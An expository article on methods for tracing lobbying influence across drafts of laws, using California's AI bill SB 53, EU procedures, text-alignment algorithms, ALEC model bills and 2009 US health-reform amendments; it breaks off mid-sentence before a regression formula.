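# Tracing industry influence on safety provisions across drafts of AI rules

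## What drafts record and what counts as influence

Laws and codes of practice on artificial intelligence go through several drafts before they take effect. Between drafts, companies, trade associations, safety groups, governments and individual legislators press for changes, some in published letters and some in private meetings. Comparing the drafts shows which rules became weaker or stronger, but it is much harder to work out who brought about a change. Political scientists have developed several methods for doing this, from algorithms that find copied wording to drafting histories coded by hand.

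California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on developers of the most powerful AI models, shows the difficulty. In July it gained a provision (one identifiable rule within a law or code) requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the July 16 hearing, gives the wording and the reasons for it. On August 29 the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the audits. Its *Preliminary Results* (2025) records the decision in one sentence and gives no reason. In September the privacy committee published a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the audits first among the changes.

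The remark suggests that industry caused this change, since the bill's opponents were mostly business and technology associations. But it covers thirteen changes at once and does not match any of them to a request. Wiener and one of the bill's sponsors give a different explanation in the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). They credit the last round of amendments to talks with stakeholders and with the administration of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill. The industry letters that the committee excerpted do not show that industry caused the change either, because the July letters were about a draft that did not yet contain the audits, and the September letter was about one that no longer did.

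### What each procedure leaves in public

A drafting history is the sequence of versions of a text, with the amendments, comments and meetings that came between them. The procedure determines how much of it outsiders can see.

In California a legislator introduces the bill, often with outside groups as its official sponsors. It then goes to policy committees, which leave the richest record of any stage. Their staff analyses can reprint proposed amendments word for word, give reasons for them, list supporters and opponents, and excerpt letters. Bills that cost money go on to an appropriations committee, which leaves a thinner record. Many wait on its "suspense file", which the committee clears in a single sitting. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), 261 bills were on the file on August 29. The Assembly Appropriations Committee marked dozens of that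 day's changes as "author's amendments", but not the change to SB 53. The missing label suggests that the idea did not come from Wiener, the bill's author, but doesn't show whose it was.

Members can amend a bill again on the floor, as they did with SB 53 on September 5, a week before the final Assembly vote, LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows. The texts of such amendments are public, and the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) notes that the Chief Clerk keeps them on file for anyone who asks. The conversations behind them are not public. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a news report from early September, says the industry made its complaints mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion pieces. State lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the money it spent, but not the wording it wanted.

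Official summaries are a poor substitute for the drafts. The floor analysis of the September 2 version of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) repeats the July list of the privacy committee's additions almost word for word but omits the audits. Its opening summary also wrongly includes a duty on operators of computing clusters, which belonged to the bill's vetoed predecessor.

The European Commission proposes European Union regulations, which apply directly as law in every member state. It publishes the comments it receives in public consultations and an assessment of each proposal's likely effects, but the drafts that circulate between its departments stay internal unless someone leaks them. The European Parliament's part of the history is the easiest to trace, because members propose amendments under their own names and the Parliament publishes them. But the political groups meet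 privately to negotiate the compromise amendments that decide most committee votes. The Council, where the national governments sit, works through a series of compromise texts and restricts access to many of them while talks continue.

The next stage is the trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission on the final text. The negotiators use a table with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the provisional compromise. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled, in *De Capitani v Parliament*, that the Parliament could not withhold the fourth column as a general rule, but outsiders still have to request it. A change made in trilogue may therefore have no visible author, even if the same change might have carried a member's name in a parliamentary committee.

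An EU code of practice has the thinnest record of the three. For general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems), the Commission's AI Office organises the drafting, independent experts write the text, and companies, civil-society groups and academics comment on each draft. The drafts are public, but nobody tables or votes on named amendments, and comments become public mainly when participants post their own. The drafts may therefore be the only public evidence that a sentence was removed.

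### Influence, preference attainment and text reuse

Three terms are easy to run together when a draft moves towards what a lobby group wanted.

Influence is a difference in the final text that would not have arisen without a group's action. Preference attainment is how close the final text comes to what the group asked for, whatever the cause. Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. Influence is much harder to establish than preference attainment because researchers can read the final text, and often the group's request, but can never observe the text that would have emerged had the group done nothing.

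Each of them can occur alone. Suppose a draft bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

- Preference attainment alone: a trade group writes in to ask for 15 days. The bill's author had already agreed on 15 days with the governor's office, and the new clause shares no phrase with the letter. The group has what it wanted and made no difference.
- Influence alone: the group asks for the whole clause to go. The author had been planning to cut the limit to 24 hours, and now drops that plan to keep the peace. The final text still has 72 hours. The group's request failed and the two drafts are identical, yet without the group the rule would have been stricter.
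- Text reuse alone: the group quotes the clause at length in order to attack it, and the legislators take no notice.

The last case is common. In a July 2025 letter that the privacy committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted SB 53's duty to publish a safety protocol and objected to the level of detail. An algorithm that looks for shared passages would flag the match, even though the words came from the bill.

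Sometimes legislators name their source. The same committee added a revenue floor to SB 53, so that only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue would count as large. Its analysis notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently used that figure in its own transparency proposal. This is much better evidence than a bare match, because it shows that the drafters knew of the company's proposal, but it doesn't settle *y*₀. The committee's stated reason was to spare smaller startups, and it might have added some revenue floor anyway, so Anthropic's most plausible contribution was the $100 million figure.

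### Lobbying as a subsidy

How lobbying works also affects what a researcher should expect to find in the drafts. In exchange theories, lobbying is a trade, typically of campaign money for votes. In persuasion theories, lobbyists know things legislators do not, such as how voters in a district feel about an issue, and change legislators' minds by sharing that information selectively.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued that neither vote buying nor persuasion fits the evidence well. No court would enforce a trade of money for votes, and the sums look absurdly small. In one careful study they discuss, farm groups "bought" votes with extra contributions of about $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during the debate on the 1990 bill. If lobbying worked by persuasion, lobbyists should focus on undecided legislators, but they spend most of their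 effort on those who already agree with them.

Hall and Deardorff instead argue that lobbying is mostly a subsidy to allies, "a matching grant of costly policy information, political intelligence, and labor". They assume that legislators have to work to affect policy, by writing bills, proposing amendments and building coalitions, and that their time, staff and information are scarce. They also assume that legislators care about several issues, some more than others. A legislator who wants to do more on an issue but lacks the time will therefore do more when a lobbyist provides analysis and draft text, even though the legislator's goals haven't changed. Hall and Deardorff offer this as a complement to the older theories, though they think attempts to change legislators' preferences are relatively uncommon.

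If they are right, shared wording should turn up most often where the legislator already agreed with the group. Copied text is then good evidence that the group did work for the legislator, but weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The group's influence, if any, may be that the provision exists at all, because without its help the legislator would have spent the time on another bill. Persuasion can also leave no shared wording, as when a legislator drops a clause after a meeting. Text matching has particular trouble with deletions, such as the removal of SB 53's audits, because a deleted clause leaves no new wording to compare.

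The theory applies to safety groups as well as to companies. SB 53's sponsors, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, were all advocacy groups working with a senator who already wanted such a law. It is less clear how far the theory applies in Europe. Hall and Deardorff based it on what is known about the US Congress, and a Commission official or the expert chair of a code does not choose issues the way a legislator does.

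### Coding the direction of a change

Direction coding means judging, by stated criteria, whether a change makes a provision stronger, weaker or neither, regardless of who wanted the change. Research on US federal regulations provides a good precedent. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared proposed rules with final ones to see whether the amount of regulation had gone up or down, then compared the result with what public commenters had asked for.

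AI rules often change in several ways at once, so a single scale from weaker to stronger is too coarse. The privacy committee grouped its July amendments to SB 53 under transparency, scoping, incident reporting, auditing and enforcement. The five dimensions below largely follow those headings and add the strength of the duty itself. The last column shows a way SB 53 became weaker between the July amendments and the text the committee analysed in September.

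| Dimension | A change is stronger if | A change is weaker if | Example from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | the rule covers more developers, models or harms | it covers fewer | The revenue floor for the full duties rises from $100 million to $500 million |
| Strength of duty | "encouraged" becomes "shall", or an exception goes | "shall" becomes "encouraged", or an exception appears | Large developers no longer have to report incidents with their less compute-intensive models, and the bill only encourages them to |
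| Outside verification | someone other than the developer has to check compliance | that check disappears or becomes optional | The annual audits disappear |
| Disclosure | more information goes out, sooner or to more people | less goes out, later or to fewer people | Risk assessments of models in internal use go to a state office as confidential summaries instead of onto the developer's website |
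| Enforcement or liability | penalties rise, or more people can bring a case | penalties fall, or fewer people can | The highest penalty falls from $10 million to $1 million |

A coder compares one provision at a time between two named drafts and codes it as weaker, stronger or unchanged on each dimension. The coder does not add the codes into a total, because losing an audit and losing a line of a report are not equally large changes.

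SB 53's treatment of smaller developers shows why the dimensions need separate codes. The July amendments imposed the full set of duties on developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $100 million a year, and no duties on developers that earned less. The September text raised the revenue threshold for the full duties to $500 million, but it required every developer past the computing threshold to report critical incidents and publish a short report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

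This is stronger in scope, since a developer with $50 million in revenue had no duties before and now has some. It is weaker on disclosure, since a developer with $300 million in revenue no longer has to publish a safety protocol or its risk assessment results. It is also weaker on enforcement, because the civil penalty described in the committee's September account applies only to large developers.

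People at the time described the change in opposite ways. The committee's staff listed it among the ways the bill had become narrower. According to the CalMatters transcript, Adam Billen of Encode said at the same hearing that the amendments added transparency requirements for small developers. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. The September 2 draft already had the $500 million floor and put no such duties on anyone below it, so compared with that draft, the short reports clearly strengthened the bill.

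A change can also strengthen a provision in some cases and weaken it in others within one dimension, and then the coder has to split the provision. The July version of SB 53 scaled its penalties. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of at most $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation, while repeated, knowing and dangerous violations could carry fines of $10 million each. The September text set a single ceiling of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. The maximum fine for the worst conduct therefore fell to a tenth of its July level, while the maximum for a late report rose a hundredfold. The trade associations complained about a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error.

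A change can also be coded "weaker" when it isn't what industry asked for. The privacy committee counted the $500 million floor among the concessions to the opposition. But in the letter excerpted in the same analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the bill let small developers off, and asked for rules based on the risk of the model rather than the size of the company. Some of their members may have welcomed the higher floor in private, but on the written evidence, these opponents had argued against this weakening. A coder therefore has to record each group's demands separately from the direction of the change.

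## Model bills copied in US state legislatures

A model bill is a bill that an outside group writes for legislators to introduce. It is easier to compare with a draft law than a lobbyist's letter is, because the group's demand is already written as law. With a letter, researchers have to judge whether the draft grants what the lobbyist asked for. The method of comparing model bills with legislation by computer came from research on the US Congress, but it has been tested mainly on state legislatures, which put their bills online and receive models from groups on the left and right. The best known of these groups is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies together with mostly Republican state legislators. ALEC still issues new models every year, according to *The People's Guide to ALEC's Plan for the States* (2025) by Democracy Forward, which opposes it.

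### Tracing ideas through the Affordable Care Act

The history of H.R. 3590, the bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, shows very little about how the law's 906 pages were drafted or where they came from. The bill began as a six-page proposal on mortgage subsidies for members of the armed forces. In late 2009 the Senate replaced the whole text with a health reform, and the House later passed the Senate's version unchanged.

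Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, looked for the Act's sources in other bills. They split 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills from the same Congress into 119,704 distinct sections and searched for sections that shared wording with the Act. They wanted to find shared "policy ideas", which they defined narrowly as grants of legal authority, meaning clauses that set out what governments, private bodies or citizens can or cannot do.

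Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 bills from earlier in that Congress. Only four of those bills had become law on their own. About a quarter of the 204 had Republican sponsors, although every Republican opposed the Act. The Act's rules on nursing-home transparency, for example, matched a bill by the Republican senator Charles Grassley, who had worked on the subject since the late 1990s.

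These matches are better evidence than usual because H.R. 3590 contained nothing on health before the Senate rewrote it, so the earlier bills cannot have borrowed from it. With most laws, borrowing could run in either direction. The Act's clause giving nursing mothers break time at work is worded very much like two identical bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney, and Maloney's website described the clause as a provision of their bill. She had a political interest in claiming credit, but the wording and the dates support her. Without such evidence, the matches show only that the idea was in circulation, and Wilkerson and colleagues accept that text reuse methods "cannot establish causality".

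### How local alignment works

The algorithm behind these matches is Smith-Waterman, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. It performs local alignment, searching for the best-matching passages within two longer texts and allowing for small edits inside them. A global comparison scores the texts as a whole, so it can easily miss a copied clause in an otherwise different bill. In the break-time example, the matching passages made up only 59% of the Senate bill's section and 55% of the Act's.

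The first step is to tokenise the texts, or cut them into units, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. Wilkerson and colleagues scored single characters. In *Text as Policy*, a study of state bills, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) scored whole words, which are easier to follow by hand.

The algorithm then fills in a table with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. Each cell holds the score of the best alignment that ends at that pair of words. Linder and colleagues gave 3 points for a match and took away 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap, where a word in one text has no partner in the other. They took these values from *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), in which Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues had picked the ones that best reproduced experts' judgements about copying among 165 bills.

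If M(i, j) is the cell in row i and column j, its value is the largest of four numbers:

- M(i−1, j−1) + 3 if the two words are the same, or M(i−1, j−1) − 2 if they differ (pair them with each other)
- M(i−1, j) − 3 (leave the row's word without a partner)
- M(i, j−1) − 3 (leave the column's word without a partner)
- 0 (give up on everything so far and start afresh)

The zero is what makes the alignment local, because a long stretch of unrelated text can never drag a later match below zero.

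The table below applies the rule to a few words from the break-time clause. The rows come from Merkley's bill, which said that an employer "shall provide reasonable break time". The columns come from the Act, which added the word "a" (and a paragraph letter, omitted here). The algorithm starts from the extra row and column of zeros.

| | – | shall | provide | a | reasonable | break | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
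| – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shall | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| provide | 0 | 0 | **6** | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reasonable | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | **6** | 3 | 0 |
| break | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | **9** | 6 |
| time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | **12** |

"Shall" matches "shall", which gives 0 + 3 = 3, and "provide" matches "provide", which gives 3 + 3 = 6. The Act's "a" has no match, so the score drops to 3. Three more matches raise it to 12.

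To recover the passage, the algorithm starts at the highest score in the table and works backwards through the cells that produced it until it reaches a zero. The bold cells mark this path, called the traceback. The traceback pairs all five words of the bill with the Act's six words, leaving a gap opposite "a".

The longest exact match here is "reasonable break time", which would score only 9. Joining it to "shall provide" raises the score despite the gap penalty. If that penalty were more than 6 points, the joined passage would score less than 9 and the algorithm would report just the three words. The penalties therefore determine how much rewording still counts as the same passage.

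Both teams subtracted more points for opening a gap than for lengthening it, because someone who edits a bill often inserts several words at once. Wilkerson and colleagues added 2 points for each matching character and subtracted 1 for a mismatch, 5 for opening a gap, and another half point for each character in the gap. They borrowed these weights from genetics and left tuning them for laws to later work.

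### Filters and boilerplate

Comparing two bills of 5,000 words each with Smith-Waterman requires a table of 25 million cells, and a collection of 500,000 bills contains about 125 billion pairs. Running the algorithm on every pair in a collection that size could take thousands of years, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a project page from a research fellowship. All the large studies therefore use a faster search to choose which pairs to align.

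Wilkerson and colleagues kept only pairs of sections that shared at least five ten-word sequences. This cut 7.2 billion possible pairs to about 1.6 million and the computing time to a couple of hours. Linder and colleagues thought the filter too strict for bills from different states, where a different state name or formatting can break up a ten-word match. They used Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, to pick out the 25 most distinctive short phrases in each bill and retrieve the 500 bills most similar to it on those phrases. They then aligned each bill only with those 500.

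A filter can also lose matches that the alignment would have caught. Local alignment can spot a single copied page in a 900-page bill, but a search engine that ranks whole bills may leave such a bill out of the top 500, so the algorithm never compares it.

False matches are a bigger problem, and most of them come from boilerplate, the standard language that appears in bills on every subject, such as enacting clauses, definitions, reporting requirements and the creation of commissions. Three annotators on Wilkerson and colleagues' project read and sorted 3,400 of the stronger matches with the Affordable Care Act. Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea, and boilerplate was the largest category.

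The team trained a classifier on these labels to remove boilerplate, then found that an alignment score of 1,046 best separated shared ideas from the remaining matches. Reaching that score takes at least 523 matching characters. At that threshold the method caught 97% of the shared ideas in the sample (its recall), but only 65% of the matches it flagged were shared ideas (its precision). Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the classifier had missed, so the team labelled another 2,000 matches to improve it. The 97% doesn't account for ideas that a drafter had reworded so heavily that the algorithm didn't align them, because the sample contained only aligned passages.

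Linder and colleagues compared the vocabulary of each match with that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches and reduced the match's score in proportion to the average similarity. A match with a raw score of 200 and an average similarity of 0.4 gets a score of 200 × (1 − 0.4) = 120. This takes less work than labelling boilerplate by hand, and it treats boilerplate as a matter of degree, but Linder and colleagues had to assume that common language carries little policy. Wilkerson and colleagues assumed the same when they ignored any ten-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times. In a collection of state bills, that rule could discard the wording of a very successful model bill.

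Linder and colleagues ran three tests on 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015 to check whether their alignment scores measured similarity of policy. For the first test, they took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan support body, lists bills by topic. Pairs with scores above 100 were very likely to come from the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored far lower. On a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, alignment scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary, while guessing scored 0.06. The low recall may be partly due to the test, since two bills on the same topic can contain quite different policies.

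In the second test, total scores were 46% higher between states where one had a record of following the other's policies. The third test compared the sponsors' ideologies. Ideology made almost no difference for a typical pair of bills, but the highest-scoring pairs tended to have sponsors with similar views. All three results suggest that a high score is a good sign that two bills share policy, but that a low score is little help in judging whether they do.

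### Searching for a source

In 2015, fellows at Data Science for Social Good turned the method into a tool for journalists, the Legislative Influence Detector, which compares more than 500,000 state bills with 2,400 pieces of model legislation. For each document, Elasticsearch retrieves the 100 most similar texts and Smith-Waterman aligns them, adding 2 points for a matching word and subtracting 1 for a mismatch or gap. The team got decent results from scores above 100, which require more than 50 matching words. Because the scoring differs, this threshold is not equivalent to Linder and colleagues' 100 and cannot be compared with a character score of 1,046. Burgess and colleagues reported 45,405 cases of reuse between bills and 14,137 between a model and a bill.

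The project's main example was a 2015 Wisconsin bill that banned most abortions after the 19th week of pregnancy. Its best match was a 2012 Louisiana bill, and most of the differences were misspellings or formatting. Wisconsin's drafters may have copied Louisiana's bill, or both states may have copied a third text missing from the database. The same two explanations are possible when AI bills in different states share definitions.

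*Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, describes LobbyBack, a system for cases where the model bill is unpublished. LobbyBack groups bills that share passages and reconstructs a standard version of the common text. The reconstruction can show what the model bill probably looked like, but not who wrote it.

Even when a model bill is public, a law may resemble it because both drew on an earlier source, which can mislead attempts to trace influence. Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, studied state laws limiting insurance cover for abortion and state laws on the right to use force in self-defence. They used cosine similarity, which compares two texts' vocabularies on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how similar each law was to earlier states' laws and to an interest group's model. They then drew a network linking each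 state to the text its law most resembled. On both subjects, the interest group's model was at the centre of the network. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.948 against ALEC's 2005 model, and whole passages were identical.

But ALEC did not invent the policy. Florida had adopted a similar law earlier in 2005, and ALEC's model followed it (Jansa and Garrett 2015, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*). The Oklahoma match is therefore good evidence that ALEC helped to spread the text, but not that it originated the rule. A group was also known to have promoted a model on each subject, so the results do not show how often models are central to state policy in general.

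### Counting ALEC's bills

ALEC has attracted the most research because leaks revealed what its members wanted. Conservative activists founded it in 1973, and by 2014 about 2,000 legislators belonged to it, roughly a third of all state lawmakers, according to *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014). Legislators paid $50 a year, and companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Members draft model bills in task forces organized by subject, and corporate members have sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted.

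In his dissertation, *Whose Bills?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2016) argued that leaked model bills are a better guide to what companies want than their public statements. A company that expects to lose may publicly back a compromise it dislikes, but it has less reason to do so in private among friendly legislators. Even so, some model bills probably came from think tanks, with companies merely choosing not to block them.

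He gives the energy company Enron as an example. In the mid-1990s Enron led an ALEC task force that drafted a model bill to deregulate state electricity markets. Between 1997 and 2000, 24 states adopted some form of deregulation. Enron also had its own lobbyists in the states, and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, campaigned there in person, so it is unclear how much the model bill contributed.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015) made the broadest count of state bills derived from ALEC's model bills. They digitised nearly 1,000 leaked model bills and all state legislation from 1995 to 2013, then used a two-stage classifier to find legislation that shared either specific language or underlying concepts with a model bill. They estimated that 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8% of all those introduced) and 1,573 enacted bills (about 0.7%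 of all those enacted) derived from ALEC's models.

Those two percentages show that ALEC-derived bills passed at about the same rate as other bills. ALEC may well have put proposals on the agenda that would otherwise have been missing, but the totals don't show that an ALEC origin helped a bill pass. They don't rule it out, since ALEC's bills may have been more controversial than average.

Other counts differ a good deal. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's figure works out to about 550 bills introduced a year. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector* (2015), a set of slides, lists 1,816 from ALEC for 2010 to 2015, or at least 300 a year, and 960 from ALICE, a liberal counterpart. ALEC itself claimed 826 introductions and 115 enactments for 2009. Part of the gap must come from definitions, because a group that wants to impress its members can count any similar bill, while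 a text-alignment program counts only bills with matching wording.

### Ten thousand copied bills

In 2019, *USA Today* and *The Arizona Republic* published the largest journalistic count with the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. They found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law, and more than 4,000 benefited industry. One ALEC model, the Asbestos Transparency Act, appeared in at least 32 states and passed in 12. The model requires people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company.

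The reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from websites, news coverage and interviews, and compared them with nearly a million bills. According to the Center for Public Integrity's account of the method, the program scored a pair only if the two texts shared a keyword, such as "guns", and a string of at least six words. It first reduced words to their roots, so "walked" and "walking" counted as the same word. The score, out of 100, depended on the length of the longest shared string and on how many shared strings had at least five words and how many had at least ten.

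The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or higher. They estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copies but matched less of the model bill's text. Lowering the threshold could roughly double the count. Their list of model bills was also incomplete because many groups keep theirs private.

The program could not detect copying when a legislator took the idea and rewrote the text. Tommy Thompson, a former Wisconsin legislator and governor whom Hertel-Fernandez quotes, recalled finding ideas at ALEC meetings and taking them home to "disguise them a little bit". Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's classifier catches some of these cases because it also looks for shared concepts, and newer models trained to compare meaning may catch more. But similar ideas are weaker evidence of copying than similar sentences, because two legislators can easily think of the same rule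 but are unlikely to write the same paragraph.

A researcher who wants to measure industry influence has to sort copied bills by who wrote the model and whom it benefits, because the number of copies alone does not measure corporate power. Copying can be an efficient way to share a good law. The 10,000 copied bills included some that required sex offenders to register, made it easier for members of the military to vote, or raised penalties for human trafficking. Some models came from the Council of State Governments, an association of the states.

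### Who copies, and why

Legislators often say they copy because they lack help. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative and ALEC member, had a staff of two: his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week during the session. Hertel-Fernandez tested this explanation by combining a 1995 survey of legislators with an internal ALEC scorecard that listed 231 enactments that year. Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three.

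States enacted more model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) where legislators spent less of their time on policy and had less money for staff and research. One researcher's model predicts 14 enactments in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. It also predicts eight enactments in the most conservative legislature and three in the most liberal.

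A second analysis covered 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half of them, and about 36% of the non-Republicans, had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. Hertel-Fernandez used committee leadership as a rough measure of resources, since committee leaders have better access to staff. Among the most conservative legislators, those with no leadership post took a predicted 35% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 10% for those with three or more posts. Among the most liberal, leadership made no clear difference.

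This pattern fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, used by Hertel-Fernandez, that lobbying subsidises allies. ALEC's drafting help mattered most to legislators who already shared its aims and had little help of their own. However, Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and comes from a single year. Junior legislators may also copy bills for reasons unrelated to staff, such as to get noticed by party donors.

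Other studies disagree on whether legislators with fewer resources use ALEC's models more. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin found that legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions were more likely to introduce and enact bills derived from ALEC's proposals. But Jansa and Garrett report a study by Mary Kroeger in which legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. The evidence that conservatives use ALEC's models more is stronger than the evidence that a lack of staff leads legislators to use them.

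Linder and colleagues also found that 0.66% of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. There was no clear difference between the parties at a threshold of 1,000, but above 5,000 the Republican share was about twice the Democratic share. Linder and colleagues attribute this to a more unified Republican ideology. A group that supplied many conservative model bills would produce much the same pattern, and their data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

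Many sponsors don't know where their bills come from. *USA Today* interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill, while 20 did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. He was the main sponsor of only one and had joined the others based on short memos that did not include the text. A count of sponsors' names would rank him as the top user of model bills from ALEC and its rivals, although he had mostly been adding his name to colleagues' bills.

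The copying sometimes happens in the drafting office. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting service said that the office frequently copies from models, though the legislator decides whether to use the result. In Wisconsin, the reporters obtained a March 2017 email in which the office of the Assembly speaker, Robin Vos, asked the legislature's drafters for a bill "drafted as stated" in an attachment. The attachment contained a model campus-speech law by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank. The email shows how the model became a bill, which a similarity score alone could not do. The bill failed, but Wisconsin put the bill's ideas into new university rules, which a search of enacted laws would miss.

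## Lobbyists' letters and amendments in the 2009 US health reform

The Wisconsin email shows how one model law became a bill, but a single case can't show how often legislators grant such requests. A well-known federal example has the same limit. In 2013 the House passed a bill to roll back part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, and reporters obtained draft language that Citigroup's lobbyists had offered lawmakers. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations. To find out whether that is typical, and whether it is related to campaign money, a researcher also needs to examine the requests that failed.

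In *Buying Amendments?* (2019), the political scientist Amy McKay linked requests in the written comments of nearly 900 interest groups on US health reform to what senators then proposed. Her main subject is microlegislation, small amendments that serve a narrow interest. Sanders and Schneier credit her with the term in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023).

It is often hard to tell from a legal text whom it benefits. Sanders and Schneier give the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for the bill, which looked like a privacy measure, to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Direction coding would correctly record a stronger privacy rule but miss the commercial motive, which a record of who asked for the rule would reveal.

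### The Finance Committee's record

In spring 2009 the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee, Democrat Max Baucus and Republican Charles Grassley, began publishing papers on policy options for health reform. *Finance Leaders Release Health Care Reform Policy Options* gave the public until May 15 to comment on the first paper, on the delivery of care. Papers on insurance coverage and financing followed, and the Senate Finance Committee (2009) set a May 26 deadline for comments on the last.

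McKay's data cover the positions of 866 groups. A typical letter both reacted to proposals and made new requests. For example, Consumers Union's letter, reproduced in Consumer Reports' *Financing healthcare reform* (2009), commented on the committee's proposals and then suggested other ways to save money.

Baucus published his draft bill, known as the chairman's mark, on September 16. Members filed 564 amendments, and the committee put all of them online, which it had never done before. According to Baucus's final tally in the Senate Finance Committee's *Executive Business Meeting to Consider an Original Bill* (2009), the committee considered 135 amendments over eight days of meetings and adopted 41. The 429 amendments it did not consider are valuable to researchers because they show what senators were willing to propose under their own names.

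The last part of the record is campaign contributions. Since 2008, registered lobbyists have had to report their personal contributions. Before that, researchers mostly had to rely on data about political action committees (PACs), which collect donations and pass them on to candidates. McKay combined data on both kinds of contribution with information about fundraising events and senators' daily schedules, and linked each lobbyist to their clients and employers.

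### Matching letters to amendments

McKay used plagiarism-detection software and other methods to look for lobby groups' requests that had become amendments, according to *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, a summary by her own university, Exeter. Such software typically looks for strings of words that two documents share, which is simpler than the alignment scoring used on state bills. It can only flag possible matches, so someone then has to read both texts and decide whether the amendment does what the group asked for.

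The amendments are harder to match than finished bills. Senators filed many of them as short descriptions in plain language, so a match may depend on a single phrase. The Senate Finance Committee's files also include a note reserving the sponsors' right to change the text later.

The table shows how this works for a real amendment by Senator Jay Rockefeller. The letter in the middle row is invented, and we don't mean to imply that any group asked Rockefeller for the change.

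| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| The committee's options paper, spring 2009 | Extend payments for health information technology to more kinds of provider than the 2009 stimulus law covered |
| Letter from an association of clinics (invented) | Free clinics should be added to the list of providers eligible for technology incentives |
| Rockefeller's amendment, September 2009 | "add free clinics to the list of providers eligible for Medicare and Medicaid incentives" |

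The letter and the amendment share seven consecutive words, "to the list of providers eligible for", so the software would probably flag them. But that phrase could appear in almost any health bill. The match is convincing because both texts also name free clinics and propose the same change for them.

The top row shows that the committee had already raised the idea of paying more kinds of provider before it received any letters. In this example, the association could have contributed at most the choice of free clinics, and Rockefeller might have thought of them himself.

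Sanders and Schneier report that McKay's real matches included requests on health-care research and vaccine services. The software would find the same match if a senator had planned the amendment anyway, so Michael Munger goes too far when he calls its results "an excellent measure of influence" in his review of her book for the Independent Institute. The software also misses requests that a senator's staff reword, and language models have made rewording almost effortless.

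### What contributions and fundraisers predict

After linking requests to amendments, McKay tested whether money predicts which requests succeed. The tests covered three levels: the group, the side (the groups that want the same outcome on an issue), and the pair of one group and one senator. The pairs are the most informative because they let a researcher check whether a group's amendments came from the particular senators it had supported. Pairing 866 groups with the committee's 23 members gives 19,918 pairs.

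For each pair, the outcome is whether the senator offered an amendment that the group had requested. The main predictors are whether the group or its lobbyists gave the senator money and whether they hosted a fundraiser for the senator. The standard tool for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

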